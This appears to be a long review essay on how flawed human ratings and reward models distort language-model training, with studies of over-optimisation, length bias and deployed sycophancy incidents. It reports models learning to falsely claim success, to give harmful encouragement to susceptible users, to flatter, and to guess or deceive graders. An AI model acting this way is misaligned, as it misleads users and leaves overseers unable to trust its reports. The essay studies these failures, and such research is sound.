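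The idea about distress depends on two claims, neither of which has been tested on preference raters. The first is that people sometimes use their own mood as a clue to how good something is, and the second is that distress makes people seek closeness and reassurance. Someone who reads about violence all day might plausibly come to prefer comforting answers, but they might equally become impatient with them.

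### Subjects the rater cannot check

Ratings should be least reliable where raters cannot verify what they read, and current evidence supports this, though only indirectly. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed most about refusals, which are easy to spot, and least about factual errors, which take effort to check. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions.

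Crowdworkers also missed most cases where a response misrepresented the text in the prompt, although they could have caught these by rereading it, without specialist knowledge. When the style was left open, crowdworkers reported such misstatements in 5.0% of responses, while the researchers reported them in 15.2%. For assertive responses, the rates were 2.6% and 19.3%. Judging by the pay rates that Hosking and colleagues report, a typical crowdworker probably spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. A rater without time to check a claim may judge it no more accurately than one who lacks the knowledge to check it.

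Raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes, which was too short to read the whole passage, so the task resembles a subject the rater cannot check. One version of it produced the only error rate above 50%. Programming raters, who could run the code, made fewer errors both before and after training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in their raters, policies and time limits.

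*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that supervision will become harder the further an AI system's abilities exceed its overseer's. This assumption underlies Google DeepMind's safety plans and is not a measured result. To test it directly, researchers could show the same raters equally persuasive right and wrong answers in subjects they know and subjects they don't, with the same time for each. If the raters made more errors in the unfamiliar subjects, collecting ordinary ratings in a domain missing from the training data, such as tax law, would replace an extrapolation error with a rater bias.

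### What more expertise and time can fix

Better raters might make fewer mistakes than the hurried crowdworkers in these experiments. When Hosking and colleagues reviewed responses carefully themselves, they found factual errors nearly five times as often as the crowdworkers did. But the researchers had more time, took more care and had more interest in the outcome, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered. They suggest training and rewarding a selected group of raters, but did not test this.

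Untimed review can also settle questions that hurried review cannot. Errors in the reading task could be measured only because groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers.

However, collecting the original ratings without a time limit did not stop the policy from learning to mislead hurried raters later. One of the two reading reward models was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit. After the policy was trained with that reward model, later raters accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. These later raters had only three minutes, so they might have done better with more time.

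A cheaper change is to ask raters a different question. Raters who marked specific errors before giving an overall score gave more weight to almost every kind of error than raters who only gave a score. This can help only with errors that raters notice, which may be why some developers also give raters critiques written by an AI. A checklist of errors also reflects its designer's priorities, so raters may neglect any fault it leaves out.

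## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed reward model

A reward model can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still make a policy worse. Training and best-of-n sampling both search for responses with high scores, and a response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Searching harder finds more of the overrated responses, so an error too rare to affect pairwise accuracy can end up in most of the answers people see.

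### Best-of-n by hand

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus a random error with standard deviation 0.5. However, one response in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but gets a score of 6. The reward model still picks the better response in about 85% of random pairs, because this flaw lowers its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

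| n | Distance from the starting policy (nats) | Chance that the sample includes a flawed response | Average score of the chosen response | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 5.1 | −0.8 |

The score keeps rising, but quality peaks and then falls below its starting point. With only the random error and not the flaw, the chosen response's quality would average four fifths of its score at every n, so quality would keep rising too.

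The distance in the table is the KL divergence, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Let q be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than the chosen one. For a random response, every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Best-of-n makes a response at position q more likely by a factor of n × q^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses:

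KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log q) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log q averages −1/n for the best of n responses. At n = 16, the distance is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. If no two responses tie, the distance depends only on n, so it is the same for a perfect reward model and a useless one.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Paying people to judge thousands of responses at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and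 used the gold model to measure the true quality of the policy's responses.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The values of α, which determines the early gains, and β, which determines how quickly they turn into losses, depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would be 0.90 at n = 16, peak at 1.00 near n = 147, and fall to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

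Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A distance that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

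Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The experiment isolates this extrapolation error well because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. For the same reason, the curves leave out systematic rater bias. If people preferred confident mistakes, a gold model trained on their choices would score an increase in such mistakes as an improvement. The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed this effect with real raters, whose approval rose while correctness barely changed.

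### What later work confirmed and revised

The curve also appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can begin before training has completed one pass through the preference data.

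Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the improvement over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

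Here K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, K is 1.84, so the ceiling is 1.92σ. A perfect reward model would achieve 1.77σ.

The second term in the minimum limits how much optimisation the ratings can support. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/100,000, log(1 + 2pM) is log 7, or 1.9 nats, which is barely more than best-of-16 uses. If no rated response is relevant to the prompt, the limit is zero. This limit is too low for real reward models, because the mathematical model assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another. What real reward models learn about one subject does carry over to others, though not reliably.

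To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best gold score each reward model could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log M. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better. The tests covered best-of-n and a calculated version of ideal KL-penalised training, but not actual policy training or human ratings.

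### How a preference for length grows

A mild preference for longer answers in the ratings can grow at each stage of training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human choices between answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange), and synthetic conversations (RLCD).

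To separate length from other improvements, they grouped responses that differed in length by no more than 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group could not come from a shift to longer answers.

| Data | Preferred response was the longer one | Average length before and after training | Share of the score gain that remained at similar length |
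|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. Yet among several answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and training more than doubled the length of the policy's answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers grew only to 120 tokens, which allowed a better comparison. The share was still only 15%.

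The growth in response length begins in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that it gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in most training pairs. When it scored one response much higher, that was usually the longer one, even when the prediction was wrong. Optimisation then increases any feature that high-scoring responses share. Shapira and colleagues proved this for agreement with the user.

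Singhal and colleagues also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length. AI judges imitating human raters compared the trained policies' answers with those of the policy before training.

| Data | Win rate after training with the reward model | Win rate after training on length alone | Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers |
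|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The reward models added almost nothing that these judges could detect, but the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won more often than the longest of eight answers from the model before that training, even though its answers averaged 118 tokens and the others averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to be more descriptive to reach the target length.

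These models date from 2023, and the direction of the bias may have changed since. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models give long answers lower scores, and training against one could make a policy's answers too short.

### Training on simulated users' feedback

Developers can also train on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which is free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the risk of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky decision or answers to political questions. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to win these users' approval, with no separate reward model.

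The policy started out almost entirely well behaved, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It learned to claim success when a booking failed, because the simulated user could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage harmful wishes the user expressed. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

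In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the support conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to give harmful encouragement to these users and appropriate answers to almost everyone else.

A policy trained on user feedback can learn to give harmful answers to susceptible users even if they make up only 2% of users. It can respond differently to different prompts, and nearly all the feedback on prompts from susceptible users favours the harmful answer. If the policy had to give everyone the same answer, feedback from the other 98% would outweigh theirs. Paid raters are less exposed to such targeting because the policy normally has no information about them.

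Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks mostly did not detect the change. Scores often stayed the same after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. When the researchers let the policy write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Mixing in safety training data improved the benchmark scores but otherwise did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped falsely reporting success and instead persuaded users not to book.

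Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results do not show how many real people would reward it. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The feedback accurately recorded the simulated users' reactions, so the failure is a form of systematic rater bias rather than extrapolation error.

### When training on chat improves maths

Other experiments show that training against an imperfect reward model can bring broad improvements. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no instruction training, on 5,000 prompts each. They used the same PPO settings for every copy and varied only the prompts and the reward. One reward checked the final answer to a maths problem. The other was the score from the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was not given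 the correct answer.

| Test | Before training | Maths prompts, answer check | Maths prompts, reward model | Chat prompts, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.1% | 61.1% | 57.6% | 56.4% |
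| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 34.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned maths, nearly matched training on maths problems with an answer check. The two methods differed by three problems out of 500 on MATH500. Training with the answer check did slightly better on the hardest maths and on one of the programming tests, but it produced a policy that was much worse at conversation.

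The low starting scores are part of the explanation. Before training, the model solved AIME problems in 7.7% of attempts, but it solved 33% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Training could therefore raise accuracy by making good reasoning more frequent, without teaching new mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained it to follow instructions, gained less. Its score on MATH500 rose from 43.6% to 47.2% with chat prompts and to 46.8% with the answer check.

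A reward model doesn't need to be very accurate to have this effect. Suppose it scores careful reasoning 0.2 points above hasty reasoning on average, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. It would rank a single pair correctly only 56% of the time. But each of Yin and colleagues' training runs scored about 61,000 responses. Averaging over that many shrinks the random error in the gap to about 0.01 points, far less than the 0.2-point gap itself. Averaging wouldn't remove a systematic preference for length either.

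Habits such as working through a problem step by step and finishing the answer help in both chat and maths. If training on chat prompts strengthens these habits, they may carry over to maths because the same network answers both kinds of prompt. Yin and colleagues did not test this mechanism. They suggest that a strong reward model may also recognise signs of correctness without being given the answer.

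Most of the policy's prompts in the experiment contained no maths, but the ratings used to train the reward model may have included it. Skywork's model could already judge maths far better than chance. The result therefore shows that a policy's gains can transfer between subjects, but not that a reward model can score maths well without being trained on maths ratings.

The conversation results have a different weakness, because language models judged them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the chat-trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, though it stayed well ahead of the policies trained with answer checks. Its answers grew longer here too, typically reaching 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with 434 to 440 for the policies trained with answer checks. On a second conversation test, adjusting for length and formatting lowered its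 win rate only from 79.4% to 77.0%.

These gains are compatible with the over-optimisation curves, which rise before they fall. Each run lasted only 60 rounds, and the conversation score was still rising at the end. The chat-trained policy's score on MBPP fell from 61.1% to 56.4% during the last third of training. With 399 problems, this drop could be chance or an early sign of decline.

### How far the drift penalty protects

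Yin and colleagues' policies improved without a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that also succeeded without one, and proposes correcting the reward instead.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the reward model's errors.

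The penalty does help prevent obviously degenerate text. When Singhal and colleagues trained models to optimize length alone, removing the penalty lowered the win rate from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT.

Penalizing distance from the starting policy has done less against subtler errors. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that the policy exploited the training judge's errors similarly at every weight.

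One reason is that the KL divergence measures how far a policy moves but not in which direction, so the penalty is the same whether the policy shifts towards careful reasoning or flattery.

Some developers periodically replace the frozen copy with the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero. In theory, doing this k times has the same effect as dividing β by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the two methods reached similar reward-model scores, but true quality was significantly higher with the replacements than with the smaller β.

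A strong penalty can also block useful changes. In an experiment with verifiable rewards, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training had been reducing the share of answers that exploited the checker, but the stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model's mix of honest and exploitative answers.

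## How the failures appear in deployed assistants

In the training experiments, researchers knew which reward the policy had learned from. People who use a finished assistant see only its answers, and the developer has usually combined several rewards without publishing the details. Much of what outsiders know about flawed rewards in real products therefore comes from developers' own accounts. OpenAI has published two detailed ones.

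### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

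OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

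A small change in the weights of two rewards can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.9 points above. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.06 points lower overall. At 30%, it scores 0.06 points higher. If a policy flatters half the time before training and β is 0.1, ideal training would change that rate to 35% with the 20% weight and to 65% with the 30% weight.

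These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and that it had "likely" amplified the shift.

If users did give flattering responses more thumbs-ups, the failure was a systematic rater bias, as it was with Williams and colleagues' simulated users. The users were also rating responses to their own prompts, which is the situation that worried Schulman and in which Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be largest.

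### What the tests showed before launch

OpenAI's safety evaluations of the update had focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch excessive agreement with ordinary ones. Its other checks showed little sign of the problem.

| Check | Result before launch | Why it gave little warning |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | No deployment test tracked sycophancy |
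| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | It measured users' approval, as the new reward did |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |

The A/B test compared the old and new versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether its answers are better or just more flattering. Testing more users would not have shown which.

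OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the experts' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI also said that people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This may have been a distribution shift in the prompts, if OpenAI's ratings and tests dated from a time when people mostly asked about other things. OpenAI has not published which subjects its ratings covered. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress, and that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80% by OpenAI's own standard.

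### A reward that favoured goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI searched ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

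Use rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT that came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If creature words had no effect on the reward, one would expect about half. OpenAI did not give the number of datasets or the average difference in score, so the figure shows that the effect was fairly consistent but not how large it was.

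OpenAI does not say whether this reward was trained on human ratings. It might have come from a reward model fitted to people's choices, or from a language model instructed to score playfulness. If people did rate the answers, they might have liked the metaphors themselves, or they might have liked playful answers in general, and a reward model could then have learned to treat creatures as a sign of playfulness. A prompted language model could make the same mistake without any human ratings. The incident is therefore good evidence of a flawed reward, but not necessarily of flawed ratings.

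OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, yet the habit also appeared without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of response. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 5% of responses under the Nerdy instructions, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05% of responses without them.

The policy generalised the habit to responses without the Nerdy instructions, much as Yin and colleagues' policies became better at maths after training on chat. The reward never scored those responses, so the spread was not an extrapolation error by the reward. A developer who checks a reward only on the prompts where it applies would therefore miss some of its effects.

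The habit also passed from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

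By then OpenAI had retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talking about these and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

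The mentions of goblins did little harm, and anyone could find them with a word search. A slight tendency to reassure people could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice.

### Llama 4 and the voting leaderboard

A developer can also tune a model to the tastes of people who vote on a public leaderboard. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena). Willison corrected his report of this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* because the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta had credited the score to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement.

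In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta replied that it was experimenting with many variants. LMArena changed its policies and separately ranked the released version, which placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

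LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). This fits the preference for headings, lists and bold type that Movva and colleagues found in votes from the same website.

It is unclear from these sources whether Meta used Arena votes, a reward model or neither to customise the model. Selection among variants could have contributed. A developer that makes 20 variants of a model and enters the one that test voters like best is doing best-of-n on whole models, with people in place of the reward model.

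The voters may also have been right that the experimental version was more pleasant to talk to, but their votes do not show whether its answers were more accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes wider problems with Chatbot Arena and attributes some of them to design choices and concessions to large providers that accumulated over time.

### How often assistants side with the user

These incidents involved particular model versions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to find out how common sycophancy is in general. A language model judged whether each response endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

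One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. The AI models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent or forging a supervisor's signature.

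Cheng and colleagues report that, on general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people, who did so 39% of the time. The 48% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. That would make the models' rate about 87%. If the 48% were a relative increase, the rate would be about 58%.

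The rates for harmful actions and general advice exclude responses that took no clear position. For harmful actions, a typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of 6,560 prompts (22%) and endorsed the action in 47% of those, or roughly 10% of all the prompts. The 10% figure may understate sycophancy, because some of the excluded responses may have encouraged the user less directly.

The rates look lower in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used automatic classifiers to find about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. The classifiers found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and, on these figures, about a third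 of the sycophantic ones.

This 9% is compatible with the 51% on the Reddit posts because the samples and definitions differed. Anthropic's sample included every kind of request for guidance, whereas Cheng and colleagues had selected posts where agreement was a mistake. Anthropic used another Claude model to detect behavior such as unwillingness to push back and praise out of proportion to an idea's merit, and people checked only a small part of that model's work.

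Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic thinks Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, combined with hearing only one side of a story, makes it harder to stay neutral. The difference might also arise because users push back more on subjects where Claude is sycophantic anyway. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas.

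Newer models appear to be less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, after adding training examples for such conversations. It cautions that it cannot attribute the drop to those examples because many things change between models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for a model trained with a sycophancy score as part of the reward. In early tests with live traffic, the model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users than the latest GPT-4o did. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. The system card does not state whether the same automatic judge supplied both the reward and the test score. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning which sycophantic responses the judge misses.

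Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Flattery in a chat is a problem mainly if it changes what people think or do. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. With half of them, the model endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and with the other half it disapproved.

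People who had talked to the sycophantic model felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The results were similar in the two other experiments, where people read a reply to an imagined conflict. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

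A rater comparing the two kinds of response would probably choose the sycophantic one, so a reward model trained on such choices would learn to favour it. Cheng and colleagues argue that optimising for immediate satisfaction has likely already made assistants more sycophantic, though they did not train any models.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So it is unclear how much of the difference came from the sycophantic model making people more certain and how much from the other model making them less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly object that the comparison does not show how people would have judged without any AI.

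In their own experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI model before deciding, while a control group decided without AI. The model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. If this had distorted decisions, people who started on opposite sides would have ended up further apart.

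The participants' choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Before seeing the results, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted the opposite. With a version of the model instructed to be more sycophantic, choices were no more or less polarised than without AI. Sycophancy therefore did influence people, but the arguments and facts in the ordinary version's answers outweighed it. The ordinary version also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

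Both studies may be right about their own subjects. Someone deciding how to invest can use a new argument whichever side it supports. In a quarrel, the model has only one party's account and few independent facts to add.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with a sycophantic model than after one with a neutral model. This suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the effect in the earlier study, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

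Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral model. They did not spend less time with other people, and they were no less intellectually humble. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from a measure the researchers had labelled exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

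When another 500 people tried three models, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one over a neutral or a challenging one. Many of them said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already agreeable, so people may like validation only up to a point. They may also want understanding when they describe a painful situation and information when they have to invest money. In either case, the bias that raters pass on to a reward model would depend on the subjects they discuss.

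After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. The three-week study gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Participants felt better understood by the sycophantic model as the weeks passed, and they consistently rated its conversations more helpful. An assistant could therefore keep its users satisfied for a long time and still give them biased advice.

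### Confident errors that users cannot check

An assistant that always gives a confident answer will be wrong more often than one that sometimes admits it does not know. The results below, from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, show how much this can matter. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, without searching the web. The last column is the remainder.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
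|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The two small models gave nearly the same share of correct answers, so they seem to have known about the same amount. But o4-mini guessed almost every time and made nearly three times as many errors as the other model. Although lack of knowledge can explain why a model fails to answer correctly, it doesn't explain why the model guesses instead of declining to answer.

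One possible reason, according to OpenAI, is that models may learn in training to be overconfident or to "trick" fallible graders, because success earns a high reward. In one test, researchers asked models about images they had removed. Deceptive responses, which included answering as if the model could see the image, made up 87% of o3's responses. The rate was 9% for GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained on similar impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The system card does not specify whether the graders in earlier training were people, reward models or automatic checks.

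Human ratings could produce the same habit of guessing. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in assertive answers, and all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones. But a checker also rewards guessing, without any human bias, if it gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know".

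Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The lowest rate in the latest results is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2025 the lowest was 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025), although the benchmark has since changed version. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but is not among the three models that guess least. In earlier results, from April 2026, models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so a good overall score does not guarantee reliability in any one of them.

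Users often fail to notice such errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 77 people worked on three tasks with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who missed more of it tended to read the task carelessly and to copy and paste often, and they sometimes accepted a false claim even after hesitating over it.

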